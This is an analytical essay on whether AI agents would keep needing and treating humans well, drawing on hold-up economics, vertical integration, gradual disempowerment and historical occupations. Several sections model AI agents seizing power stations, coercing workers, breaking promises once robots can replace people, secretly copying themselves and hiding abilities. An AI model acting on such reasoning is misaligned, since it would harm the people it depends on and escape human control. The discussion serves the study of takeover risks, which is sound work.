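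Firms need people both as workers and as customers. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does the work, wages shrink and people have less to spend. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. If automation triples output to 300 but cuts the workers' share to 10 per cent, they receive 30, half as much as before. AI companies could also bid up the price of land and energy. Dollars would still be useful for trade between companies, so AI agents could depend on human-made money while most humans had little of it.

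The paper calls it relative disempowerment when people stay comfortable but lose influence, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle even to meet basic needs.

The closest historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue. These states can pay their soldiers and buy the loyalty of powerful families without taxing most citizens, so they have less need to listen to those citizens. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the same comparison and warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate."

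This weakening could begin while AI agents still needed humans for physical work. Suppose AI took over most office work ten years before robots could repair a power line. Governments might come to rely on taxes from AI companies, and accountants would lose much of their bargaining power while electricians kept theirs. The need premise would still be true, because AI agents would still need electricians. But the need for people's taxes and office work, which protects far more people, would already have declined.

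### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might be unable to stop this process even if they noticed it, because the institutions they would use to stop it would be changing too. Companies that profit from automation could spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and a government that taxed those companies would have its own reason to let them continue. This is plausible, but tobacco companies eventually faced strict laws in many countries, so it doesn't follow that voters would always lose.

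*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* and a related one for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. Losing power might itself interrupt that progress. If a third of office workers lost their jobs within five years, they could elect a government that taxed or restricted AI, while governments still depended on their votes. A slower change would give them more elections in which to do this, but would also make each year's losses easier to ignore.

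Economists have other reasons to doubt that human work will lose its value. Salib and Goldstein note that as farms and factories became more efficient, their share of the economy shrank, and more spending went to work that was harder to speed up. If AI makes most goods very cheap, people might spend most of their money on nurses and musicians. That would protect human incomes only if customers still preferred humans for these jobs and could pay them.

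The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Retired people in many countries do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Institutions can therefore keep protecting people after the need that helped create those institutions has faded. But neither case shows what would happen if a government needed hardly anyone, because Norway still has human soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and retired people have working children who will one day retire.

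### Preserving dependence on purpose

People could try to keep AI agents dependent on humans by law, for example by requiring a human signature on every contract. But an agent could pay somebody to sign whatever it sent, and signers would have little power if others were willing to replace them. The rule would help more if signers had the time and knowledge to recognize bad contracts and couldn't be fired for refusing to sign them.

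Salib and Goldstein would let AI agents trade but deny them some other rights. They fear that a right to copy themselves would soon leave humans greatly outnumbered, and that a right to improve themselves could upset the balance that makes peace worthwhile. They would also deny agents a broad right to privacy, because agents could use it to hide new abilities. These limits depend on humans detecting and stopping secret copying, which becomes harder as AI agents take over computer security.

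The AI researcher Andrew Critch wants to preserve industries that serve humans and are of no use to machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. He fears "industrial dehumanization", in which automated industries gradually become able to supply one another without serving people. In 2024 he estimated about a 50 per cent chance that this would lead to human extinction, on top of a 35 per cent chance of extinction after humans lost control of an early advanced system. He thinks making AI obedient wouldn't solve the problem, because some of the people giving the orders would accept machines as humanity's successors.

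Critch's remedy is to give businesses a financial interest in human survival. A power company can sell its electricity to a data centre if a town disappears, but a hospital needs human patients. If hospitals, farms and schools stay rich enough, they can lobby for the land, energy and laws that people need. Critch helped to start a healthcare company partly for this reason.

The plan assumes that people will still have money to spend, or governments willing to spend it for them. If wages collapse, hospitals lose income and political influence just when people need hospitals to lobby for them. Critch accepts that humans must keep some economic or political power, so the industries he wants to protect could reinforce that power but couldn't replace it. A company that needs human customers may also treat them badly. Tobacco companies sell only to humans, and they fought for decades to keep selling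 a product that killed many of their customers.

Binder doubts that any country could hold back automation for long. He argues that if one American state banned robots, their makers would build in a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up while China did not, China would gain a far larger industrial base. Even if the two countries agreed to a ban, others could still allow robots. His argument assumes that automation could happen almost anywhere and would be extremely profitable, as implied by his estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

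This objection applies less to Critch's plan than to a ban, since a country can have both robots and hospitals. But Critch also wants worldwide coordination to stop competition from pushing human industries aside, and Binder gives good reasons to think such coordination would be difficult.

Restraint would be easier to enforce if permissive countries couldn't get the equipment. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its release, so governments can at least try to limit who uses a powerful model. A few countries that controlled the supply of advanced chips might be able to impose limits on everyone else until others learned to make the chips. The supplier countries would also have to obey the limits themselves, although they could gain more than anyone by automating first.

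## The hold-up problem and vertical integration

People who control something an AI agent needs, such as a chip factory or a power station, can threaten to withhold it. This gives the agent a reason to treat them well, but also a reason to stop depending on them. Economists have studied the same conflict between firms since the 1970s.

A hold-up happens when one partner has made a relationship-specific investment, which is worth much more inside the partnership than outside it, and the other partner uses this to demand better terms. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of a printer who installs a press for a publisher at an agreed $5,500 a day. The press costs $4,000 a day to pay for and $1,500 to run, so the printer just breaks even. The only other publisher nearby would pay at most $3,500.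 Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and cut its payment to just over $3,500. The printer will probably accept, because moving the press would bring in even less.

The printer can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that doesn't appear today loses today's readers, so a printer who fakes a breakdown may be able to get more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspapers generally owned their presses and book publishers generally didn't. A book can wait a week, and a press anywhere in the country can print it.

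Oliver Williamson, who did much to develop the theory, called this kind of behaviour opportunism, meaning the pursuit of self-interest with guile. He stressed that the danger grows after the parties sign. Ten printers may compete for a contract, but once one has installed a press, that printer and the publisher can't easily replace each other.

### A profitable project that nobody starts

Suppose a buyer has to spend 100 on equipment that works with only one supplier's product. The output will be worth 180 and the supplier's cost is 40, so the total gain is 180 − 100 − 40 = 40. The two could agree on a price of 60, which would leave each with 20.

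But once the buyer has spent the 100, the supplier can refuse to deliver at that price. The buyer can't get the 100 back, so the two are now bargaining over 180 − 40 = 140. If they split it equally, each gets 70, which leaves the buyer with a net loss of 30 after the 100 investment. A buyer who foresees this doesn't invest, so neither gains anything.

The buyer can avoid the hold-up problem through vertical integration, which means taking over a stage of production that a supplier used to handle. If production costs the buyer k more than it costs the supplier, the buyer gains 40 − k by integrating, so it benefits whenever k is below 40. It would integrate even if its own cost were 79, almost twice the supplier's.

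This weakens the cost premise. An AI agent might replace human suppliers who are much cheaper than machines, just because it doesn't trust them to keep to the agreed price. The suppliers would be better off if they could make a promise they couldn't break.

### What an owner gains and what an owner can't buy

It isn't obvious why buying a supplier should stop its workers from demanding more. Grossman and Hart's answer, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), starts from the expense of writing a contract that covers everything. They define ownership as the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. If a power company and a data centre didn't agree on who gets electricity during a heatwave, the owner of the power station decides.

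When one side buys this right, the other loses it, which can weaken the other's incentive to invest. Suppose the engineers at an independent power station could find a way to save 50 by putting in effort worth 20. If they expect to keep half the saving, they do the work. If an AI agent owned the station, it could use their method and keep all 50, so they wouldn't do the work, and a net gain of 30 would be lost. In Grossman and Hart's theory, one firm should buy another only if gaining control improves its own management's work more than losing control harms the other's.

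Human suppliers therefore have some protection from takeover while their ideas and effort matter. They lose it if machines do the work, because a robot's output doesn't depend on who owns the building.

Buying a company doesn't give the buyer ownership of its employees. Klein and colleagues note that a firm can dismiss a worker who neglects its machines, but a worker with a special ability to maintain them can still take advantage of the firm. An AI agent that owned every power station in a country could still face a strike by the people who ran them. To remove that risk completely, it would have to replace them or force them to work.

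### General Motors and Fisher Body

The standard example of hold-up is General Motors' dealings with Fisher Body, which made car bodies. In Klein and colleagues' account, General Motors agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. That promise protected Fisher, which needed expensive machinery to stamp metal. To protect General Motors, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent and barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than other customers. Demand for closed cars then rose steeply. General Motors came to think the price far too high, and Fisher refused to build its plants next to General Motors' own. General Motors bought Fisher in 1926.

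Benjamin Klein later added that the contract rewarded waste. If Fisher hired a worker for $1,000 instead of using a machine, it could add $176 to the bill as profit.

Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, denied that any hold-up took place. Coase, whose 1937 article on why firms exist had started this line of research, went back to the company records. General Motors had already bought 60 per cent of Fisher Body in 1919, although the terms left the Fisher brothers in charge for five years, and it bought the rest in 1926. Between 1922 and 1925, Fisher built body plants close to General Motors factories in Flint, Lansing, Pontiac and several other places. Fred Fisher joined General Motors' board in 1921, and his brother Lawrence became head of Cadillac in 1925. Coase thought it ludicrous that men in such positions would have cheated the company.

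Other researchers have also rejected the hold-up story. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, found trust rather than opportunism in the years before the merger. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) concludes that the 1919 contract was enough to prevent hold-up, and mentions better coordination of production as another possible reason for merging. Benjamin Klein has continued to defend the hold-up story, and Peter Klein (2007), in *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase*, quotes his claim that newer evidence shows how Fisher held up General Motors in 1922.

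Coase is convincing about where the plants were, but his evidence includes a dispute that looks much like the one in the theory. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, testified that Fisher Body was unwilling to invest in plants beside General Motors' factories. Such plants would presumably have been worth much less to any other customer. General Motors paid for at least one plant, and in 1922 the two companies agreed that General Motors would own others and lease them to Fisher. So the possibility of hold-up can shape a partnership even if no hold-up occurs, and the remedy can be much milder than a takeover.

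General Motors kept the Fishers after the merger, too. It wanted their skills, gave them its own shares in exchange for theirs, and soon had four of the brothers on its board. A firm that buys another usually needs many of its employees, but an AI agent that took over a power station would need the engineers only until robots could do their jobs.

### The wider evidence on integration

One disputed merger is poor evidence of how firms usually behave. According to *The holdup game*, economists took little interest in Fisher Body as an example until Coase questioned it in 1987, so the case did not become famous for being typical.

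Vertical integration is common. *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (Lafontaine and Slade, 2007) reports that in the United States, transactions inside firms are worth about as much as transactions in markets. Studies of individual industries broadly support the link between integration and specialised investment. In 1982, Kirk Monteverde and David Teece found that Ford and General Motors were more likely to make a component themselves if it took more engineering effort to develop. Paul Joskow found that owners of power stations built beside a coal mine tended either to own the mine or to sign contracts lasting decades, while owners of stations that could buy coal from many mines signed shorter contracts.

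Evidence on shops and restaurants fits the idea that ownership affects effort. Lafontaine and Slade find that companies let independent owners run more of their outlets where the local owner's effort matters most, and own more outlets themselves where the brand is more valuable.

Lafontaine and Slade warn that many of the studies have statistical problems, but they consider the combined evidence strong. One difficulty is that firms that fear hold-up also avoid specialised investments, as Klein and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore see few of the cases where the fear was greatest, because those projects never started.

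### Humans as suppliers of power, chips and repairs

An AI agent's reason to take over a supply depends on how quickly losing that supply would harm the agent and how hard it would be to find another supplier.

Electricity poses a hold-up problem similar to that of newspaper printing. A data centre can't move, it usually depends on one grid, and its batteries and generators can replace that grid for only a limited time. The people who control the grid could therefore demand a great deal at short notice, so an AI agent would have good reason to want its own power station.

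A data centre that gets no new chips can keep using its old ones for years, so a boycott by chip makers would stop AI from growing long before it stopped AI from running. But very few firms can make the most advanced chips. Taking over chip-making would probably be less urgent for an agent than taking over power generation, and much harder.

Whether a repair worker can hold anybody up depends on how hard the worker is to replace. An ordinary electrician is too easy to replace, but the only technician who understands a cooling system could ask for a large pay rise.

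AI agents could also hold up humans. A town that builds a power station for one data centre is in the same position as the printer with the press. If nobody else nearby needs so much electricity, the agent running the data centre can cut its payments once the station is finished, and the town will keep supplying power as long as the payments cover its running costs. The agent can do this even though it needs the electricity, which counts against the treatment premise.

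### Why a strike helps now and hurts later

In the stay-or-switch rule used earlier, an agent keeps its human crews as long as the cost of switching to robots, S, exceeds the yearly saving a divided by the discount rate r. If strikes and sudden demands are likely to cost the agent another h a year, it keeps the crews only while

S > (a + h)/r.

If S is 300, r is 10 per cent and a is 20, the robots are worth a/r, or 200, to the agent. That is less than S, so reliable crews keep their jobs. If h is 15, the robots are worth (a + h)/r, or 350, and the agent buys them.

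In the short run, a strike can still succeed. Suppose the robots would take five years to build and test, and every year without power costs the agent 100. The agent would rather pay the crews an extra 40 a year than go without power. But once it pays the extra 40, robots would save it 60 a year instead of 20, and a saving of 60 a year is worth 600, twice what the robots cost. It therefore makes sense for the agent to accept the crews' demands and order the robots immediately. Governments respond similarly to embargoes when they subsidise domestic supplies that cost more than imports.

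People could promise to strike only if AI agents mistreated somebody. This would keep h low for an agent that meant to behave well, if it trusted the promise. It might not, because a later government or union could define mistreatment differently. It might also fear that people would cut its power to shut it down for good. Agents that planned to treat people badly would have the strongest reason to build robots first.

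If people gave up the threat to withhold supplies altogether, the crews would probably keep their jobs for longer, but they would have no way to resist a pay cut or something worse. The power to withhold supplies therefore supports the treatment premise while people have it, but weakens the duration premise.

### Contracts and second suppliers

A buyer that fears hold-up doesn't have to take over its supplier. Coase came to this view as a student in 1932, when American businessmen told him that contracts could deal with the problem. For example, a buyer could own the specialised equipment in its supplier's factory. Coase visited A. O. Smith in Milwaukee, which made car frames mainly for General Motors, using machinery that largely suited only General Motors' cars. The two firms worked well together for decades without merging.

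Contracts work less well when courts are slow. Klein and colleagues mention that Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the courts had not decided the lawsuits, and the customers who settled had received substantially less than the contracts promised. An AI agent can't sue at present, so it would depend on its owner to enforce a contract.

A second supplier reduces the risk without help from a court. If a data centre can draw power from two independent companies, neither can charge much more than the other, and only a joint strike would cut off its power. This lowers h and gives the agent less reason to buy robots. Competition between human suppliers could therefore prolong AI agents' dependence on people, though the crews would lose most of their bargaining power and earn less.

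### Hostages

In 1983, Williamson proposed that partners could make their promises believable by exchanging hostages, as medieval kings did with their children. In business, a hostage is anything valuable that a party will lose if it breaks the deal. In the example of the buyer with specialised equipment, the supplier earns 20 if it keeps to the agreed price of 60, but 70 if it holds up the buyer, so it gains 50 by cheating. If the supplier gives a third party a deposit of 51 that it would lose by cheating, it does better to keep its word, and the buyer can safely invest.

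The best hostage is worth a lot to the party that gives it but little to the party that holds it, because a buyer that could keep the 51 would be tempted to accuse an honest supplier of cheating.

Klein and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at the ice-cream chain Tastee-Freez. Franchisees had to buy all their ice-cream equipment except one patented part, which the company rented to them for a dollar a month. A franchisee expelled for poor quality had to return the part, and the rest of the equipment was then worth much less. This also exposed franchisees to abuse, because the company could have expelled all of them once the chain had finished growing. Klein and colleagues knew of no evidence that this had happened, and thought the damage to the brand's value would help discourage it.

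An AI agent could offer people a hostage by running some of its most important work in a data centre that they could switch off. A copy of its software would be a poor hostage, since the agent could make another for almost nothing. People could offer a hostage in return by investing their pensions in data centres, so that a strike would cost them money too. This exchange would make both sides' promises more believable, but only while people could keep control of the agent's data centre, since an agent that could take it back by force would have little to lose.

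### Reputation when the end is in sight

Most business partners seldom go to court, and rely on the fact that a partner who cheats loses future business. Coase thought this was usually enough to prevent hold-up. According to Klein and colleagues, it works only if the future business is worth more to each partner than the most it could gain by cheating once.

Suppose an AI agent could gain 50 by breaking a promise to its human suppliers, who would then refuse to work with it. Their cooperation is worth 10 a year to the agent, or 100 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent if it continues indefinitely, so the agent keeps its promise. If the agent expects robots to replace the suppliers in five years, their cooperation is worth only about 38 today, and the agent gains more by breaking the promise now. The same is true whenever it expects the robots within seven years.

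Klein and colleagues note that trust can break down if both sides know which deal will be their last. Each expects the other to cheat in the last deal, so neither has a reason to behave well in the deal before it, and so on back to the present. The agent's concern for its reputation could therefore stop protecting human suppliers years before they lost their jobs. The agent might still want a good reputation with other AI agents, but those agents might not care how it treated humans.

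### What AI companies did in 2025 and 2026

Firms run by people made all the choices described here. Their behaviour is evidence of what buyers do when they depend heavily on a few suppliers, but AI agents might behave differently.

Several companies have reduced their dependence on Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, by designing their own. Google has done so for about a decade, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta followed. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it would develop chips with Broadcom. A November 2026 headline on Yicai's *OpenAI与SpaceX合作 旗下模型将登陆Grok Build* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team was training its next model on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's own chip business. Another describes Microsoft, long a close partner of OpenAI, as promoting its own models and moving from one partner to several. Most companies that design chips still pay another firm, often TSMC in Taiwan,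 to make them, and that manufacturer is their hardest supplier to replace.

Power is similar. Elon Musk's AI company xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre in Memphis, which gave it electricity sooner than the grid could. The turbines still needed gas from a pipeline and parts from a manufacturer. xAI was probably motivated more by speed than by fear of hold-up. Many of the companies that designed their own chips were likewise probably motivated more by Nvidia's high prices.

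The clearest recent case of a supplier threatening to withdraw is OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor, a program that helps people write code with AI models from several companies. Musk's company SpaceX, which by then included xAI, bought Cursor for $60 billion in a deal that closed on 14 August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a strong coding agent to compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and was already training a model with Cursor. Two weeks after the purchase closed, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that Cursor would lose access to OpenAI's models on 12 November. OpenAI said that Musk's companies had broken its terms before, and that its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

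In September, IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) predicted that OpenAI's decision to withdraw its models from Cursor would push companies towards combining their own models with their own coding tools. But the cut-off never took place. OpenAI extended the deadline when it came, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that kept OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build.

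This is only partly a case of hold-up. OpenAI threatened to withhold something its customer used and then got better terms, namely stronger protections on how people could use its models and their output. Neither company disclosed the price, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI also got more money. SpaceX's takeover of Cursor also prompted the threat to withhold supply, whereas in the usual story a takeover is a response to such a threat. And Cursor was never completely dependent on OpenAI, since it offered other companies' models and its users could have kept using OpenAI's by paying OpenAI directly.

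Neither side has fully explained the change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before going public, and that SpaceX may have hoped OpenAI would rent space in its data centres, as Anthropic reportedly does for $1.25 billion a month. If SpaceX supplied OpenAI with computing power while buying models from it, each could hurt the other by breaking off, as if they had exchanged hostages.

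SpaceX has gone further than most towards supplying itself. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* describes a strategy that runs from making chips to training models and selling software to developers. Cotra notes that AI companies could try to integrate vertically where other parts of their supply chain were slow to automate. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years once AI systems had the necessary abilities. The companies' recent choices show that they are willing to supply some of their own needs, but are weak evidence of how fast they could supply the rest. Designing a chip or installing a gas turbine is far easier than building a chip factory that runs without people.

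## Seizing infrastructure compared with running it

An AI agent that didn't want to buy electricity or build its own power station could seize an existing one. But the station would produce electricity only if somebody or something kept it running. If an agent can run what it has seized without the goodwill of the people who used to run it, the treatment premise fails.

Whether seized infrastructure keeps running depends on what it needs. A solar panel works unattended for years. A chip factory needs experts whose knowledge nobody else has. A coal mine needs many workers, but an overseer can tell them what to do and measure their output in tons.

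Suppose that willing workers produce output worth Q and cost W in pay and decent conditions. Coerced workers produce only a fraction f of that output, and it costs C to feed, guard and check them. Coercion leaves the agent better off when

fQ − C > Q − W.

If normal output (Q) is worth 100, wages (W) are 60 and controlling coerced workers (C) costs 20, the agent gains by coercion only if those workers produce more than 60 per cent of normal output. If cameras and software cut C to 5, the threshold falls to 45 per cent. The treatment premise therefore holds only where coerced workers produce little or cost a lot to control.

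### Sea slugs with stolen chloroplasts

Some animals live partly on stolen equipment that runs unattended. *Elysia chlorotica*, a green sea slug from the east coast of North America, pierces a thread-like alga and sucks out the contents. It digests most of the contents but keeps the chloroplasts, the parts that use light to make sugar, in cells lining its gut. In aquariums, adults given light but no food have lived for around nine months with chloroplasts that still worked. Most related slugs digest their stolen chloroplasts within days or weeks.

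Biologists were puzzled that chloroplasts kept working inside the slug, because light constantly damages their proteins. The genes for more than 90 per cent of those proteins are in the alga's nucleus, which the slug does not keep. In 2008, Rumpho and colleagues reported finding an algal gene in the slug's own DNA, which suggested that slugs had acquired the means to repair chloroplasts. But Bhattacharya and colleagues found no sign of such genes when they sequenced DNA from the slug's eggs in 2013, and a 2021 study of another species that keeps its chloroplasts for months found none either. A more likely explanation is that certain algae have unusually durable chloroplasts, which still carry a gene that helps to replace the protein that light damages most.

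The chloroplasts may also matter less to the slug than they seem to. In 2014, Christa and colleagues kept two species in the dark or blocked photosynthesis with a chemical, and the slugs still survived for weeks. Starving slugs can digest their chloroplasts, which may therefore serve partly as a food store.

The slug can't make new chloroplasts or pass them on in its eggs, so each generation has to take them from living algae. Slugs depend on algae, but that gives them no reason to treat any alga well, since they can empty one cell and move on to the next. An AI agent that had seized chips and solar panels would be in a similar position. It could run for years without help, and when the equipment wore out, it would need more and could try to take it from someone else.

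### What conquerors got from occupied countries

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concluded that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. Many scholars of war had thought that conquering an industrial country was no longer profitable, because its people would be too nationalistic to work for an invader. Liberman tested this view on Germany's occupations in both world wars, the occupation of Germany's Ruhr district in 1923, Japan's empire, and the Soviet Union's control of Eastern Europe.

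*Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a critical review by Alex Danchev, reports Liberman's estimate that an unwilling subject country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. A conqueror that can put 40 per cent of its own output into a war can therefore expect to extract about 20 per cent of the subject country's. Liberman thinks that economic development helps the invader by providing more ways to put pressure on people and giving them more reason to collaborate. For example, a factory worker who loses his wages and ration card has no land to grow food on.

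Germany extracted much of France's output between 1940 and 1944 with a small occupying force. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) summarises research by three economists who found that the French paid Germany 479 billion francs, with payments reaching 55.5 per cent of French output in 1943. The true share was probably lower, because the output figures miss much of the black market, but the payments also leave out what the Germans seized. The occupation needed fewer than 40,000 Germans, who were too old or unfit for the front. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, attributes the steady flow of resources to collaboration by the French elite and passive acceptance by most of the population.

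People can go along like this even if nearly all of them want the occupier gone. Suppose ending the occupation is worth 1,000 to a worker, and he would lose 10 in wages and food by going on strike. If his strike raises the chance of liberation by one in a thousand, he can expect to gain 1 and lose 10. If everyone went on strike, they might succeed, but each worker does better by leaving it to the others.

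Liberman also found that West Europeans contributed far more per head to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Russians, whom the Germans generally treated much worse. This could support the premise that people produce more when they are treated better, but Western economies were more productive to begin with, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. Germany's need for French workers also didn't protect everyone in France. German and French authorities deported about 75,000 Jews from the country, most of whom were murdered.

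Danchev objects that Liberman defines profit too narrowly, because conquest provoked other powers into wars that Germany and Japan lost. Liberman accepts that the response of other powers makes most expansion unprofitable. He also thinks that if the Allies hadn't intervened and the German army had stayed loyal and brutal, occupied Europe might still have been working for the Nazis when he wrote. On this view, foreign armies protected Europeans better than the occupier's need for their labour did. AI agents might likewise hold back from seizing infrastructure if they faced a strong rival, human or AI, but a group of agents with no rival would lack that reason.

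### Passive resistance in the Ruhr

People in the Ruhr, a German coal-mining district, refused to work for the French and Belgian troops who entered on 11 January 1923, after Germany fell behind on the coal it owed as reparations for the First World War. The resistance began in the labour movement and spread to officials and businesses, according to 1914-1918-online's *Ruhr Occupation* (2016). Railway staff refused to cooperate. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, coal companies moved to Hamburg, which left the occupiers without the companies' files or personnel.

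The British government later gave Parliament figures for the coal the Allies had received, which Hansard (1924) records.

| Period | Average coal received per month (tons) |
|---|---|
| 1922, before the occupation | 1,505,000 |
| January to September 1923, during the resistance | 547,700 |
| October 1923 to January 1924, after the resistance | 996,400 |

The figure for the resistance period includes 129,600 tons a month that Germany kept sending to Italy. The other Allies therefore got about 418,000 tons, a little over a quarter of what all of them together had received in 1922.

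The occupiers seem to have become better at extracting coal even while the resistance lasted. TIME reported a German claim that the occupiers got only 238,000 tons in the first three months. German officials had a reason to give a low number, but if it is right, the average for the next six months was nearly 590,000 tons. The mines also kept working, for which Rosenberg (1936), in *A History of the German Republic*, blames the owners. He says they feared the losses from closing the pits, although the government had offered compensation.

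Resistance harmed the resisters more than the occupiers. The occupiers' blockade disrupted food supplies, and families elsewhere in Germany took in 300,000 starving children. The German government's support for idle mines and factories helped to destroy its currency. Chancellor Gustav Stresemann called off the resistance on 26 September, after eight and a half months. The Allies then received about two thirds as much coal as in 1922, even though they had won no goodwill.

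Historians disagree about whether the occupation paid. Conan Fischer, in the 1914-1918-online article, thinks that France gained little materially. Marks (1978), in *The Myths of Reparations*, puts the net receipts at nearly 900 million gold marks, most of it from after the resistance ended. The two views are closer than they seem, because France had to share the receipts and its own finances were getting worse. It needed American loans, and the settlement that came with them required it to leave. As in the Second World War, pressure from other powers ended the occupation after the workers' refusal had failed to end it.

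Power-station workers might do better against an AI agent than the miners did against France, because a data centre can't go without power for nearly as long as the months France could go without coal. But the workers would have to outlast the agent's backup power, and they would need food and electricity in the meantime.

### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

A nuclear power station takes more expertise to run than a coal mine. In March 2022, Russian forces captured Europe's largest, at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. Its Ukrainian staff kept reactors generating under occupation until the last one stopped that September. The plant has supplied no electricity to the grid since.

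*IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that all six reactors at the Zaporizhzhia plant, which could once produce 5.7 gigawatts, were in cold shutdown in November 2026. The reactors still need cooling, and the plant had just lost its only remaining outside power line, so it had to rely on diesel generators for the 28th time in the war. It was switching off its heating to save fuel.

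Before the full-scale invasion, 159 specialists were licensed to operate the reactors at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. By April 2026 only 22 were left, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant "not a major issue"*. Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that ran the plant, says this is far below the safe number. It accuses Russia of detaining and torturing employees and pressing them to sign contracts with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights group, counts at least 78 employees who were illegally detained and abused. But Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, called the plant "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown." Keeping a reactor in cold shutdown takes fewer licensed operators than running one.

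Russia got no electricity from the Zaporizhzhia plant, but the evidence doesn't show that this was because it drove the experts away. There are other good reasons not to restart the reactors. The plant is on the front line and has had only one power line, which is unreliable. UA.News' *All six power units at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, the cooling pond is nearly three metres below its required level. Even a full and willing staff might not have been able to run the plant safely in these conditions. Russia could also bring in its own engineers who know this type of reactor.

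The people who stayed have nevertheless helped to keep six reactors safe for more than four years under an occupier that many of them had good reason to hate. Many live in the next town, so an accident would endanger their own families. An AI agent that seized infrastructure people also rely on could exploit the same motive. Workers at a seized power station might keep running it because it also supplied the local hospital.

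### Whether a seized chip factory would work

In 2022, Mark Liu, then chairman of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC, told CNN that nobody could control his company by force. He said an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, software and help diagnosing faults.

Liu's claim is plausible but untested, and he had an interest in discouraging an invasion. His argument is mainly about suppliers abroad who would stop helping, so we can learn little from it about how an owner must treat engineers in Taiwan. It would no longer apply if an AI agent also controlled those suppliers.

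Running seized chip factories would also require the engineers' knowledge. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. If he is right, an AI agent would have a strong reason to keep those people alive, but it might still try to force them to work.

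Coerced experts have sometimes done excellent work. The Soviet secret police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed the Tu-2, a successful bomber, in a prison design office. His jailers could judge his work by flying the plane. They fed their designers better than other prisoners and could offer them release, so they didn't rely on threats alone.

An overseer can more easily test whether a chip works than whether an engineer is withholding what she knows. Suppose the share of working chips falls from 80 to 60 per cent, and one engineer suspects a faulty valve. If she says she doesn't know the cause, it is hard to prove that she is hiding something. Experts therefore have some protection as long as their employer can't tell ignorance from refusal. They lose it as AI systems learn enough about the factory to diagnose such faults themselves.

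### Nexperia, a company in two halves

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, shows that it is possible to have legal control of a company without controlling its production. Carmakers use its simple chips in large numbers. Its European factories make many of the wafers, the silicon discs that hold the chips, and a plant in China cuts most of those wafers into chips and packages them.

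In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia under a Cold War-era law because it feared that knowledge and production would leave Europe. A court then suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, the founder of Nexperia's owner, Wingtech. Neither measure gave the Dutch side control of the Chinese plant. China blocked the plant's exports, and Honda had to stop making some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the ban after a few weeks and the Dutch government gave up its powers in November, but the court's measures stayed in force. Headquarters said the Chinese unit was ignoring its instructions, and the unit complained that it was no longer being sent wafers.

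Each half then accused the other of trying to operate without it. *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions* (Jacobs) describes a $300 million plan to expand a factory in Malaysia and a goal of moving 90 per cent of production sourcing outside China by mid-2026. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Nexperia was demanding $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the claim.

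The dispute was still unresolved in mid-November. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court had ordered Wingtech not to interfere while court-appointed officials looked for investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but the officials deny planning to divide the company. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reports that in October, Nexperia's headquarters said it had received no substantive answer to its requests for financial data on its own Chinese subsidiaries.

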